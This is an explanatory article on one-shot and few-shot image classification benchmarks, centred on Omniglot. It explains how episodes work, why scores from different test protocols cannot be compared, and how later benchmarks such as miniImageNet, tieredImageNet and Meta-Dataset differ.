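# One-shot and few-shot learning benchmarks: what Omniglot and its successors measure, and how to read their scores

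## What a one-shot learning benchmark is

A one-shot learning benchmark is a standard test of whether a system can recognise a new class after seeing a single labelled example. A few-shot benchmark gives the system a handful of examples per class. The examples are usually images, and a class might be a breed of dog or a letter of an alphabet. The best-known benchmark uses Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Researchers report the percentage of right answers or, in some papers, of wrong ones.

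One-shot learning benchmarks grew out of a comparison between people and image classifiers. Miller, Matsakis and Viola (2000), in *Learning from One Example Through Shared Densities on Transforms*, noted that people could recognise the euro sign, then new, in a wide variety of styles after seeing it once, while the leading digit classifiers trained on 6,000 samples of each digit. Lake, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2011), in *One shot learning of simple visual concepts*, gave the example that a person who has seen one Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle, can then tell Segways from scooters and unicycles. For photographs of objects, the usual point of comparison is ImageNet, a very large labelled collection. The version documented in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with at least 732 in each. Lake, Salakhutdinov and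 Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, gave ImageNet's size as about 1,200 examples per class.

People can often learn from one example, but not always. Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, had 70 people learn to tell apart pairs of unfamiliar computer-generated objects, shown at random sizes and angles. After one picture and feedback on whether their answer was right, participants were correct 65% of the time (guessing gives 50%). They needed about four pictures to reach 75%, and after 99 they were at 87%. In a second experiment, participants practised on a single picture of each object and then saw altered versions. They were almost perfect when the object had moved or had a new background, but their accuracy with blur, a change of size or a turn in depth depended on how large the change was. Whether one example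 is enough therefore depends on the material, and handwritten characters, which are flat and face the viewer, are among the easier kinds.

### One episode, step by step

A modern one-shot learning benchmark consists of many small tasks, called episodes. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) described the basic task as "N-way k-shot", meaning N candidate classes with k labelled examples of each. *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2026) defines an episode the same way.

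Before running any episodes, researchers split the classes into groups that don't overlap. The system may train on one group, called the background set or, in many papers, the "base classes". The test classes come from the rest. In Omniglot's original split, the background set holds 964 characters from 30 alphabets. Some benchmarks also set aside a third group of classes for tuning the system.

A 5-way 1-shot episode on Omniglot then goes like this:

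1. The test program picks five characters at random from the test classes and numbers them 1 to 5. The numbers mean nothing outside this episode; in the next one, "3" will be some other character.
2. For each character it picks one of the 20 drawings. These five images, with their numbers attached, are the support set.
3. From the 19 drawings that remain of each character it picks, say, 15 more. These 75 images are the queries, and the program keeps their labels back.
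4. The system assigns every query to one of the five classes.
5. The program compares the answers with the true labels. If 66 of the 75 are right, the score for the episode is 88%.

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) gives pseudocode for the same order of draws. *Shallow Deep Learning Can Still Excel in Fine-Grained Few-Shot Learning* (2025) describes 15 queries per class as the common choice.

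Most of the technical complexity is in step 4. Many systems use an embedding there, which is a list of numbers that a trained network produces to represent an item, so that similar items lie close together. The network that Snell and colleagues used on Omniglot turns an image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 values) into 64 numbers. With one example per class, the system can give each query the label of the support image whose 64 numbers are nearest to the query's. The network need not change during the episode, although some systems do adjust it.

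The usual baseline for a score is the chance level, the score expected from pure guessing. With N equally common classes, this is 1/N. A system that guesses would therefore get about 15 of the 75 queries right in a 5-way episode, or 20%, and would score 5% in a 20-way episode. The number of shots doesn't affect the chance level. A 5-way 5-shot episode has 25 support images instead of five, but guessing would still score 20%.

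A score from a single episode is unreliable because the five characters drawn may happen to look nothing alike or nearly identical. Researchers therefore report the average score over many episodes. Snell and colleagues used 1,000 episodes for Omniglot and 600 for a benchmark of photographs.

The word "episode" can refer to training as well as testing. Many systems train on episodes drawn from the background set, following the idea behind meta-learning that practising on many small tasks lets a system learn a new one from few examples. The program uses the queries' true labels to correct the network in a training episode, but only to calculate the score in a test episode. The letters used to describe episodes also vary. *Where, How, and When* (2026), a paper on video understanding, follows the common usage, in which N is the number of classes and K is the number of examples of each, and names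 1 and 5 as the most common values of K. But *Shallow Deep Learning Can Still Excel in Fine-Grained Few-Shot Learning* swaps the letters and writes "K-Way N-Shot". In both versions, the letter or number before "way" gives the number of candidate classes, and the one before "shot" gives the number of labelled examples of each.

### From object categories to Omniglot

Researchers studied one-shot learning before this format existed. In 2000, Miller and colleagues built a classifier for the ten digits from one training example of each. It got 89.3% of test digits right, while a plain template-matching method with the same amount of training data got 29.7%. Their classifier did better because it also used an estimate of how handwriting tends to slant, stretch and shift, which they had made from characters other than digits. With 1,000 examples of each digit, the same approach reached 96.4%.

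The name "one-shot learning" appeared in computer vision soon afterwards. In 2003, Li, Fergus and Perona's *A Bayesian Approach to Unsupervised One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* used photographs from four categories: faces, aeroplanes, motorcycles and spotted cats. Their program learned three of the categories from hundreds of images, turned the result into a statistical expectation of what an object category looks like, and then learned the fourth from one to five images. In 2006, *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories*, by the same researchers, extended this to 101 categories, most of which they found by leafing through a dictionary for illustrated words.

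In their test, the program had to decide whether an image contained the object, rather than choose among N classes, so guessing gave 50%. It reached 82% with a single training image of a face, but stayed at chance with only the general expectation and no training image. That 82% is a much smaller improvement over guessing than 82% on a 20-way test, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

Omniglot came from cognitive science. Lake and colleagues introduced the collection in 2011 and described it as the "transpose" of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits: where MNIST has ten characters and thousands of examples of each, the new set had over 1,600 characters and 20 examples of each. They gave their systems one example of each of 20 characters, picked from different alphabets, and asked for the identity of new drawings. A model that explained each character as a set of pen strokes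 got 54.9% right. A neural network of the time got 39.6%, and a direct comparison of pixels 15.7%, against a chance level of 5%. There was plenty of room at the top, which is part of what made the set attractive. (On MNIST, with its thousands of examples per digit, even simple methods were at 95%.)

Two years later, in *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum gave people and machines the same 20-way test, now with all 20 characters from a single alphabet. Forty participants did ten trials each. No participant saw the same alphabet twice in the scored trials, because recognizing a repeated character would no longer have been one-shot learning.

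The work reached a wide audience in December 2015, when *Science* published *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum. The paper presented Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a model that represents a character as a small program for drawing it. On the 20-way test, BPL had an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people. Besides this classification task, the paper included four others: drawing new examples of a character after seeing it once, working out the strokes used to draw it, inventing further characters for an unfamiliar alphabet, and inventing characters with no alphabet as a guide.

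Machine-learning researchers took up the classification task and mostly ignored the other four. They adopted the format that Vinyals and colleagues at Google DeepMind used in 2016, which draws the candidate characters without regard to alphabet. The DeepMind group's network scored 98.1% on 5-way and 93.8% on 20-way episodes with one example per class. The group also released miniImageNet, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, so that others could run the same kind of test on natural images with less computation than the full ImageNet requires.

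The format had not yet settled, though. In the same year, *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) used Omniglot for a test in which the network saw drawings one at a time and received the correct label for each one step late. Each character appeared ten times in an episode. That paper also describes Omniglot as a test of one-shot learning. By 2019, Lake and colleagues could report that their dataset was widely used, but they complained that researchers had made the task easier by changing the splits and procedures.

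### Three claims that a high score may serve

The "one" in "one-shot" is the number of support images per class. It doesn't include what the system learned from the background set or any earlier training, and the task tests only one skill, sorting images into classes. People can therefore cite the same 98% score as evidence for claims that differ greatly in scope.

The smallest claim is that the system can sort new classes of a familiar kind. For example, after training on many characters, it can tell five new ones apart. An episode measures this quite directly, provided that the test classes were absent from training. The claim is incomplete without some account of how much the new classes can differ from the training classes. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that their method would stop working once the test tasks moved far enough from the training tasks. They also tried their Omniglot-trained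 network on MNIST digits. With ten candidates and one example of each, it scored 72%, well below the 93.8% it scored on Omniglot with twenty candidates.

A bolder claim is that the system learns from little data overall. The Segway and the euro sign bring this claim to mind, but no support set, however small, can establish it. That requires an account of all the system's earlier training or, better, scores from systems given progressively less of it. In their 2019 review, Lake and colleagues noted that most people read and write only one or a few alphabets, while the standard background set contains 30, and urged researchers to report results with a background set of five.

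A classification score is only part of the evidence for the claim in the title of the *Science* paper, that a system forms concepts at a human level or in a human way. People who have grasped a new concept can do more with it than recognise it. In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues (2022) showed 17 people eight invented shapes, one at a time, and asked them to draw new members of the same category. Other participants then matched a sample of the drawings to the right original 86% of the time, against a chance level of 12.5%. The researchers chose drawing because when the candidates are all on display, as in every N-way test, a participant can succeed by judging which two look most alike, without any richer idea of the category.

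For a machine, the corresponding evidence would be one model succeeding at several such tasks. In the 2015 study, Lake and colleagues asked judges to guess which of two sets of drawings came from BPL and which from people. The judges were right 52% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. The pattern of mistakes is another kind of evidence. Lee and DiCarlo checked whether their models did worst on the pairs of objects that people confused most. An average score can't show this, since two learners can both reach 90% and fail on entirely different things.

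## Which Omniglot test was run

A score "on Omniglot" can come from at least two tests, and it means little without knowing which. In the original 2015 test, all 20 candidate characters belong to one alphabet. In the 2016 version, which most machine-learning papers use, the candidates can come from any alphabet, and the system has about five times as many classes to train on. The same method had an error rate of 13.7% on the original test and 4.0% on the 2016 version.

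### Where the drawings came from

Lake and colleagues copied the characters of 50 alphabets in printed form from omniglot.com, an online encyclopedia of writing systems. The alphabets include those of living or historical languages, such as Hebrew, Korean and Greek, and invented ones, such as the script in the television series *Futurama*.

They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to redraw the characters. Each participant copied characters from at least one alphabet. A web page showed the printed characters in rows, with a drawing pad under each, and participants copied them as accurately as they could by dragging the mouse. They could undo strokes that went wrong. The collection has 32,460 images, 20 for each character.

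So the drawings are careful copies of printed characters, presumably often in a script the participant couldn't read. Everyday handwriting probably varies in other ways.

The web page also recorded the path and timing of every pen stroke, and each image comes with its recording. A system that trains on the recordings gets information about how people draw characters that it would otherwise have to work out from pixels, which matters when comparing scores. BPL, the model published with the dataset, learned from both the images and the recordings of the background characters, but received only images in the test.

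Lake and colleagues divided the alphabets at random into a background set of 30 and an evaluation set of 20, except that the six most common, judged by the number of Google hits, had to be in the background set. Putting these six (Latin, Greek, Japanese, Korean, Hebrew and Tagalog) there kept the scripts that human participants were most likely to know out of the test. The 20 evaluation alphabets contain 659 characters.

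### The original test

The original test uses ten of the 20 evaluation alphabets. For each one, Lake and colleagues chose 20 characters and four people whose drawings were fairly typical of that alphabet, then paired the people at random. In each pair, one person's drawings of the 20 characters form the support set, and the other person's drawings of the same characters are the queries. In each trial, the system sees one query and has to pick the matching character from the support set. Each pair provides 20 trials, so there are 40 per alphabet and 400 in all.

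Because one person drew all 20 candidates and another drew the query, a system can't find the answer by recognising handwriting. The characters of one alphabet also tend to share a style and many parts, so the system has to notice smaller differences than it would between a Korean character and a Greek one.

The test isn't as hard as it could have been, though. Where an alphabet had more than 20 characters, Lake and colleagues picked the 20 that would give the most diversity, according to the supplement to the 2015 paper. In *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning*, Kowadlo, Ahmed and Rawlinson (2019) described nearly the opposite rule, one that favoured similar characters to maximise difficulty.

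The original test has 400 fixed trials, so every system run on it is scored on the same images. Each wrong answer adds a quarter of a percentage point to the error rate. BPL's error rate of 3.3% corresponds to 13 mistakes, and the human rate of 4.5% corresponds to 18.

In their 2019 review, Lake and colleagues gave BPL's score as 3.3% in the table but 4.5% in the discussion, and they kept both figures in the journal version. Their 2015 paper confirms that 3.3% is correct. The 4.5% in the discussion is evidently the human score.

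### The 2016 version

Vinyals and colleagues drew their candidates, five or 20 at a time, from any alphabet. They also trained on 1,200 characters, instead of the 964 in the original background set, and kept the remaining 423 for evaluation. They shrank the images from 105 by 105 pixels to 28 by 28. The test program draws new episodes at random instead of using a fixed list of trials.

They also rotated the characters by multiples of 90 degrees, as an earlier group had done. Researchers call this class augmentation when each rotated version counts as a new character. An A on its side becomes a separate class, which the system has to distinguish from the upright A. With three extra versions of every character, 1,200 training classes become 4,800, though some of the additions must be near-duplicates, since a circle looks the same at any angle. The more common practice of slightly stretching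 or shifting the training images adds examples of the same classes instead.

Drawing candidates from any alphabet makes them easier to tell apart. *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017), which reports results on both kinds of test, calls the between-alphabet one "much simpler".

A split by character also doesn't guarantee that the test alphabets are entirely new to the system, as they are in the original test. *Learning to Learn with Indispensable Connections* (2023), for example, still uses 1,200 characters for training and 423 for testing, and treats each character as a separate class regardless of language. A system tested on one Sanskrit letter may therefore have trained on many of the others. Vinyals and colleagues gave the number of training characters but didn't describe how the split treated alphabets. The 2019 review counts 40 background alphabets for their version.

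The 2016 version works well enough for comparing two training methods if both use it, and its larger number of classes suits methods that train on thousands of small tasks. But scores on it are already close to the maximum. *OmniPrint* (2022), which introduces a generator of printed characters for the same kind of test, reports 5-way 1-shot scores of 98.7% and 98.8% for two methods from 2017 and concludes that Omniglot can hardly push the field further. That conclusion applies to the pooled, 5-way form of the test, since scores on the original varied considerably at the time.

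### One method, three scores

For their 2019 review, Lake and colleagues retrained prototypical networks, the method Snell and colleagues had published two years earlier, for the original test. Trained on the original background set, the networks got 13.7% of trials wrong. Adding rotated characters to the training set, which raised the number of classes from 964 to 3,856, lowered the error rate on the same test to 6.0%. Snell and colleagues had reported an error rate of 4.0% on the 20-way between-alphabet test.

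Most of the difference between 13.7% and 4.0% came with the extra training classes. Changing the candidates and adding ten more background alphabets account for only the last two points. This breakdown is rough because the rotations also made harder training episodes possible, so the drop to 6.0% reflects both more classes and harder training. Snell and colleagues' program trains on episodes with 60 candidates by default, but few alphabets have that many characters. Lake and colleagues therefore used 20 candidates when they trained without rotations and 60 when they trained with them. They also had to leave out any background alphabet that was too small for the episodes.

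A system with no background training gives a cleaner measure of how much the choice of candidates matters. Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, built one that models the ink of a single drawing as a set of overlapping blobs and compares drawings by how well their models match. They ran it on 1,000 trials of each kind of test. With 20 candidates, it got 84.2% right when the characters came from any alphabet and 71.0% when they came from one. With five candidates, the scores were 95.1% and 86.6%. Restricting the candidates to one alphabet nearly doubled the errors on the 20-way test and nearly tripled them on the 5-way test. The original test is clearly harder for a system that only compares shapes. A network that has practised telling apart the characters of one alphabet may lose less, as the step from 4.0% to 6.0% suggests.

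The table below gives the error rates of the best-known systems from 2015 to 2018, with one example per class and 20 candidates. All except BPL are neural networks or close relatives. The figures come from the 2019 review, apart from the Siamese network's between-alphabet score, which Vinyals and colleagues obtained with their own reimplementation.

| System | Original test, original background set | Within-alphabet test, augmented training | Between-alphabet test, augmented training |
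|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | – | – |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | – | – |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | – | – |
| Prototypical networks | 13.7% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Variational homoencoder | 18.7% | – | 4.8% |
| Siamese network | – | 8.0%* | 12.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparators (ARC) | – | 1.5%* | 2.5%* |
| Graph network | – | – | 2.6% |
| Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) | – | – | 4.2% |
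| Matching networks | – | – | 6.2% |

\* The developers also trained on distorted copies of the images. For the Siamese network, the 2015 supplement mentions only this kind of augmentation, not rotated classes.

Only prototypical networks have a figure in every column, because Lake and colleagues retrained them. The other models' empty cells make many comparisons impossible. MAML's 4.2% can't be compared directly with BPL's 3.3%, because MAML had easier candidates and five times as many training classes, and the table has no figure for MAML on the original test. A guess at that figure could be badly wrong, since the variational homoencoder was within a point of prototypical networks on the between-alphabet test but five points behind them on the original.

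Two rows don't fit the general pattern. ARC made fewer errors within alphabets than between them, although its developers considered the between-alphabet test simpler. The difference is small, since one percentage point on a test of 400 trials is four answers. The Siamese network's developers reported an error rate of 8.0% on the harder within-alphabet test, while Vinyals and colleagues got 12.0% on the easier between-alphabet test with a Siamese network they built and trained separately. Differences between the two networks seem to have mattered more than the choice of test. When a paper reruns somebody else's method as a baseline, the result may depend as much on how the method was rerun as on the method itself.

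The choice of test can also change whether training on episodes looks better than training an ordinary classifier. Vinyals and colleagues compared their matching networks, which train on episodes, with an ordinary classifier whose features they reused to compare new characters. On the 20-way between-alphabet test, the classifier's error rate was 30.5%, against 6.2% for matching networks. On the original test, the error rates were nearly equal, at 13.5% for the simple convolutional network, also an ordinary classifier, and 13.7% for the episode-trained prototypical networks. The comparison is imperfect because the two classifiers differed in size and design. Lake and colleagues also tried seven designs for theirs and reported the one that did best on the one-shot task itself, so the 13.5% is somewhat optimistic.

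### Results on the original test since 2019

In their 2019 review, Lake and colleagues reported that the best neural network on the original task was well behind BPL, with an error rate of 7.3%. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, later trained a network on the images of the 964 background characters, without class augmentation or pen recordings. It got 97.5% of the 400 trials right, making ten mistakes, three fewer than BPL.

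Their model compares two drawings and estimates the probability that they show the same character. It turns each drawing into a grid of 256 local features. It relates the features within each drawing to one another, then relates the features of one drawing to those of the other, so that it can match a stroke in the first with the corresponding stroke in the second. It does all this twice before producing its estimate. To classify a query drawing, the model compares it with all 20 support images and picks the one with the highest probability. Training with rotated characters raised the score slightly, to 98.25%.

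Polis and Ilin's headline result, however, is 100%, and it depends on an additional assumption. The queries in the original test come in groups of 20, with exactly one drawing of each character. A system given this information can use elimination. Suppose two queries both look most like character 7. If the system labels them separately, at least one label will be wrong. If it can use each character only once, it must give one of them a different label, and the other 18 queries help show which label is free. Polis and Ilin used a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score, and it removed all ten mistakes.

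The human participants couldn't use elimination, since they saw only one trial from each alphabet. The 97.5% figure is therefore the one to compare with people or with BPL, which scores each test image separately. Polis and Ilin call the version with elimination "full context" and write that they took the assumption from ARC. They also list two scores for ARC, 97.75% and a full-context score of 98.5%, which appears in the 2019 review as a 1.5% error rate.

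*Local Contrast Learning* (2018) had already reported a score higher than 97.5%, reaching 98.92% on the 400-trial protocol after training on 964 characters. Neither the 2019 review nor Polis and Ilin's table includes this result. It is presumably an average over several runs, since no whole number of correct answers out of 400 gives 98.92%.

Other results on the original test since 2019 are lower, and they don't rise from year to year. Their developers were mostly trying to do something besides getting the best score:

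- Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, reported an error rate of 5.7%. They wanted a single model that could also draw new examples, invent characters and divide a character into strokes. Like BPL, it learned from the pen recordings of the background set.
- Yu, Mineyev and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from One and Only One Shot*, reached 6.75% with no background set at all. Their program measures how far it has to bend one drawing, as if the drawing were on a sheet of rubber, to make it match another.
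- Kowadlo, Ahmed and Rawlinson's model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, got 86.4% right, which is an error rate of 13.6%. It trained without any labels, and its developers averaged the result over ten random starting points.

Yu and colleagues' result is perhaps the most surprising of these. With no training on other characters, their program made 27 mistakes in 400 trials, about half as many as prototypical networks made after training on 964 characters.

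Two more recent scores are harder to match to a test. *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) reports 92.25% for a method that breaks characters into strokes and measures the distance between them. The paper describes the task only as 20-way 1-shot on the dataset from the 2015 study, but 92.25% is 369 correct answers out of 400, so the score probably comes from the original trials. Zou and Kurtz reported 71.0% on a test that was also 20-way and within-alphabet, but they drew 1,000 trials of their own. Those trials may have been easier or harder than the 2015 ones, which were selected to favour diverse characters.

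### What to look up before comparing two scores

The phrase "20-way 1-shot Omniglot" doesn't identify a test. If a paper adds nothing to it, the between-alphabet version is the likelier reading, since that is what most researchers use. For a proper comparison, a reader needs the following details about both systems:

- **Candidates.** Did they come from one alphabet or from any, and how many were there? A 5-way score can't stand in for a 20-way one.
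- **Trials.** Did the researchers use the fixed 400 or draw their own? If they drew their own, did different people always draw the support image and the query?
- **Training characters.** The usual numbers are 964 and 1,200, or 3,856 and 4,800 with rotations. It also matters whether the researchers held out whole alphabets. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023), a study of drawing rather than classification, uses a split that holds out just three characters from each alphabet, so that the system trains on every script in the collection. Researchers call this the "weak generalization" split.
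- **Rotations.** Some papers treat rotated characters as new classes, while others describe rotation only as a way to get more data. The wording may also leave open whether rotated characters appear in the test, as it does in the 2016 paper by Vinyals and colleagues.
- **Distorted images.** In the 2019 review, Lake and colleagues passed on a remark by one of ARC's developers that the network needed both rotated classes and distorted images. Its score therefore can't show what the design would achieve with the original background set alone.
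- **Pen recordings.** BPL and Feinman and Lake's model learned from them, and most neural networks didn't. Having them is not always an advantage. When Polis and Ilin gave their model the pen coordinates in place of the images, its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 85.5%.
- **Separate or joint answers.** A system that labels all 20 queries together, knowing that each character occurs once, has an easier task than one that labels them singly.
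- **Tuning.** The original test uses only ten of the 20 evaluation alphabets, and some groups use the other ten to decide on a design or to choose when to stop training. Polis and Ilin did this, and so did the developers of the Siamese network. Their systems didn't learn from the test characters, but the developers could check their progress on more alphabets than the 30 in the background set.
- **Errors or accuracy.** The 2015 paper and the 2019 review report errors, while most machine-learning papers report accuracy, and mistakes creep in when people convert one to the other. Zou and Kurtz, for instance, give BPL's accuracy as 97.7% next to its error rate of 3.3%. The correct accuracy is 96.7%.

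## How the choice of classes, ways and shots sets the difficulty

With five examples per class, prototypical networks have scored 99.5% on a 5-way Omniglot test and 45% on a 20-way test with photographs. Much of that gap comes from how researchers design the tests. They decide how many candidate classes an episode has, how many labelled examples come with each, and whether every class gets the same number. They also decide how alike the candidates are and how much the test classes resemble the background set.

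### The number of candidates

Adding candidate classes lowers chance accuracy, which is 1/N for N candidates, and creates more opportunities for error even when a system isn't guessing. The system answers a query correctly only if it scores the correct class above all N − 1 wrong ones. If each wrong class independently outscores the correct one with probability q, the accuracy is (1 − q)^(N − 1).

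The matching networks of Vinyals and colleagues scored 98.1% on 5-way Omniglot with one example per class. If each of the four wrong characters independently has a probability q of being chosen over the right one, then (1 − q)^4 = 0.981 and q is about 0.0048, or roughly one in 200 comparisons. A 20-way episode has 19 wrong characters, so the formula predicts an accuracy of about 91%. The reported score was 93.8%.

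So we should expect the extra candidates to cause a fall of several points. But the prediction is a little too low, and for weaker methods it is far too low. The table applies the same arithmetic to four methods that Vinyals and colleagues tested on Omniglot with one example per class.

| Method | 5-way score | 20-way score predicted by the formula | 20-way score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching networks | 98.1% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
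| Siamese network | 96.7% | 85.3% | 88.0% |
| Features from an ordinary classifier | 80.0% | 34.6% | 69.5% |
| Direct comparison of pixels | 41.7% | 1.6% | 26.7% |

The last prediction is below the 5% that guessing would score, so the formula must be wrong. Its mistake is to use one q for every query, when some drawings are so clear that no other character comes close and others are ambiguous. Suppose that a system gets nine drawings in ten right however many candidates there are, and that the tenth has a 5% chance of losing to each wrong candidate. This system would score 98.1% with five candidates and 93.8% with 20, the same as matching networks, though other mixtures would fit too. Extra candidates lower the score less than the formula predicts because they affect only the ambiguous drawings.

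Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, proved a general version of this. Let u be the probability that the right class beats one randomly chosen wrong class on a given query. The expected accuracy with k classes is then the average of u^(k − 1) over all queries. The simple formula uses a single typical u for every query, so its predictions for larger k are too low whenever u varies. The proof assumes that the classes are a random sample and that the system scores each candidate separately, so it wouldn't cover a move from five random characters to 20 from the same alphabet.

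Both calculations also assume that the same network is used for both tests, which is often untrue. According to *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (2018), earlier researchers trained a different model for each combination of ways and shots. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019), Chen, Wang and colleagues kept the network fixed, training on 5-way episodes from miniImageNet and testing with five, ten and 20 candidate classes and five examples of each. Prototypical networks scored 73.7%, 59.2% and 45.0%. The formula predicts 50% and 23% for the ten-class and 20-class tests.

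The number of classes in an episode can also change which method scores higher. In the same experiment with a smaller network, relation networks, which learn their own measure of similarity, scored 66.6% on 5-way episodes, and a modified ordinary classifier scored 66.4%. On 20-way episodes, the classifier scored 38.0% and relation networks scored 33.7%.

### The number of examples

A single example may not be typical of its class, and more examples make up for that. On 20-way Omniglot, going from one example per class to five cut the error rate of matching networks from 6.2% to 1.5%. On miniImageNet, Snell and colleagues reported 49.4% accuracy with one example per class and 68.2% with five.

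There doesn't seem to be a rule for converting a 1-shot score into a 5-shot score, because some methods benefit more than others from extra examples. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on CUB, a collection of bird photographs sorted by species. With a small four-layer network and one example per class, matching networks scored 60.5% and prototypical networks 50.5%. With five examples, prototypical networks were slightly ahead, at 76.4% to 75.3%. In *Meta-Dataset*, Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found nearly the reverse on a broader set of tasks, where prototypical networks did best with very few examples and matching networks gained more from additional ones.

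### Random classes and dog breeds

The similarity of the candidate classes can matter more than their number. Vinyals and colleagues ran two 5-way 1-shot tests on the full ImageNet collection. In the first, they withheld 118 randomly chosen classes from training and drew the episodes from those. In the second, they did the same with all 118 classes of dog. Matching networks scored 93.2% on the random classes and 58.8% on the dogs.

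In the formula, q rose from 1.7% to 12.4%. Lowering the score that much by adding random classes instead would have taken at least 31 candidates.

A classifier trained on every class, dogs included, got about 99% right on both tests, so the photographs weren't too ambiguous to classify. Features from an ordinary classifier scored 87.6% on the random classes, well behind matching networks, but 59.8% on the dogs, one point ahead. Vinyals and colleagues suspected that their training episodes were to blame, because these mixed unrelated classes and gave the network little practice at fine distinctions. That might explain why matching networks lost their lead, but it can't explain most of the drop in scores, because the ordinary classifier never trained on episodes and fell by 28 points too.

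In the dog test, though, the candidates are more alike and the system has also never trained on anything from their family. Chen and colleagues' results help to separate these two effects. On CUB, the candidates and the background classes are all birds. An 18-layer prototypical network given five examples per class scored 86.6% there, compared with 73.7% on miniImageNet, where the candidates are much more varied. When Chen and colleagues replaced the bird background set with miniImageNet and tested on bird species again, the score fell to 62.0%.

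Similar candidates therefore don't make a test hard if the system has trained on closely related classes. Much of the drop on dogs probably came from the lack of such training.

### The successors to Omniglot

Most later benchmarks were designed to fix a particular fault in earlier ones. The table gives the basic figures for five of them.

| Benchmark | Classes | Images | Classes for training / tuning / testing | What the split keeps apart |
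|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet (2016) | 100 | 60,000 | 80 / 0 / 20, later 64 / 16 / 20 | Individual classes |
| tieredImageNet (2018) | 608 | 779,165 | 351 / 97 / 160 | Broader categories |
| CIFAR-FS (2018) | 100 | 60,000 | 64 / 16 / 20 | Individual classes |
| CUB (2011) | 200 | 11,788 | 100 / 50 / 50 | Individual species |
| Meta-Dataset (2019) | Ten datasets | Varies | Roughly 70% / 15% / 15% in eight of the datasets | Classes, plus two whole datasets |

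The original split of miniImageNet, the lighter alternative to the full ImageNet, had no separate classes for tuning. Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle published a split that did in 2017, and it became the standard. Chen and colleagues warn that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but researchers have mixed them. For example, *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* uses the later split, but the scores it lists for matching networks, 44.2% and 57%, are those Vinyals and colleagues got on the original.

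Neither split keeps related classes apart. In the later one, "pipe organ" is a training class and "electric guitar" is a test class. Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues gave this example in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018), which introduced **tieredImageNet**. They grouped ImageNet classes into 34 broader categories, such as musical instruments, and assigned each whole category to training, tuning or testing.

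The separation is still uneven. Working dogs, a test category, are close to the training categories of hounds and terriers, while other test categories, such as geological formations, are much further from anything in training. Ren and colleagues chose the test categories to vary in this way. In their experiments with one example per class, prototypical networks scored higher on tieredImageNet (46.5%) than on miniImageNet (43.6%) despite the stricter split, probably because tieredImageNet's background set has more than five times as many classes.

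**CIFAR-FS** was designed to be quick to run. Its developers considered Omniglot too simple, and training a model on miniImageNet could take several hours. They therefore applied miniImageNet's sampling criteria to CIFAR-100, an existing collection of images only 32 pixels across, and so kept the weakness of splitting by individual class. They expected the low resolution to make the task harder, but in their 5-way comparison, every method with scores on both benchmarks did better on CIFAR-FS than on miniImageNet.

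**CUB** tests fine distinctions, which random draws from ImageNet seldom require. It was an established collection before few-shot researchers adopted it. It has the weakness described above, since a system tested on 50 bird species has already trained on 100 others. Chen and colleagues proposed training on miniImageNet and testing on CUB as a more realistic alternative, since general photographs are easier to collect than photographs of rare species.

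All four benchmarks usually come with episodes that have fixed numbers of ways and shots, and each draws its training and test classes from a single collection. Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien (2019) pointed out in *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?* that using a single collection also fixes what counts as a class. In Omniglot a class is always a character, and in miniImageNet it is always a type of object.

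**Meta-Dataset** was an attempt to remove these restrictions. Triantafillou and colleagues combined ImageNet, Omniglot and CUB with collections of aircraft, textures, quick sketches, fungi, flowers, traffic signs and everyday objects. The traffic signs and everyday objects appear only in the test. For most of the datasets, an episode comes about as follows:

1. The program picks one of the datasets and then a number of classes, from five up to 50 if the dataset has that many.
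2. It sets aside the same number of queries for each class, at most ten.
3. It chooses a size for the support set at random, with a limit of 500 images in total.
4. It gives each class at least one support image and shares out the rest roughly in proportion to how many images the class has in the dataset, with some random variation.

Step 4 makes the support set unbalanced. In the flower collection, the largest class has 258 photographs and the smallest 40, so one class could easily have six times as many examples as another. The queries remain balanced, so a class with one example counts for as much as a class with 50, and a system can't score well by favouring the classes with the most examples.

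For ImageNet and Omniglot, the program also selects classes by how they are related. It may draw an ImageNet episode from a narrow group of similar objects or from a wider group, and it draws all the characters in an Omniglot episode from one alphabet. Prototypical networks scored 79.6% on the Omniglot part of the benchmark after training on eight of the datasets, including Omniglot's background alphabets, and 60.0% after training on ImageNet alone. A reader used to Omniglot scores of 98% or 99% could mistake either result for a failure.

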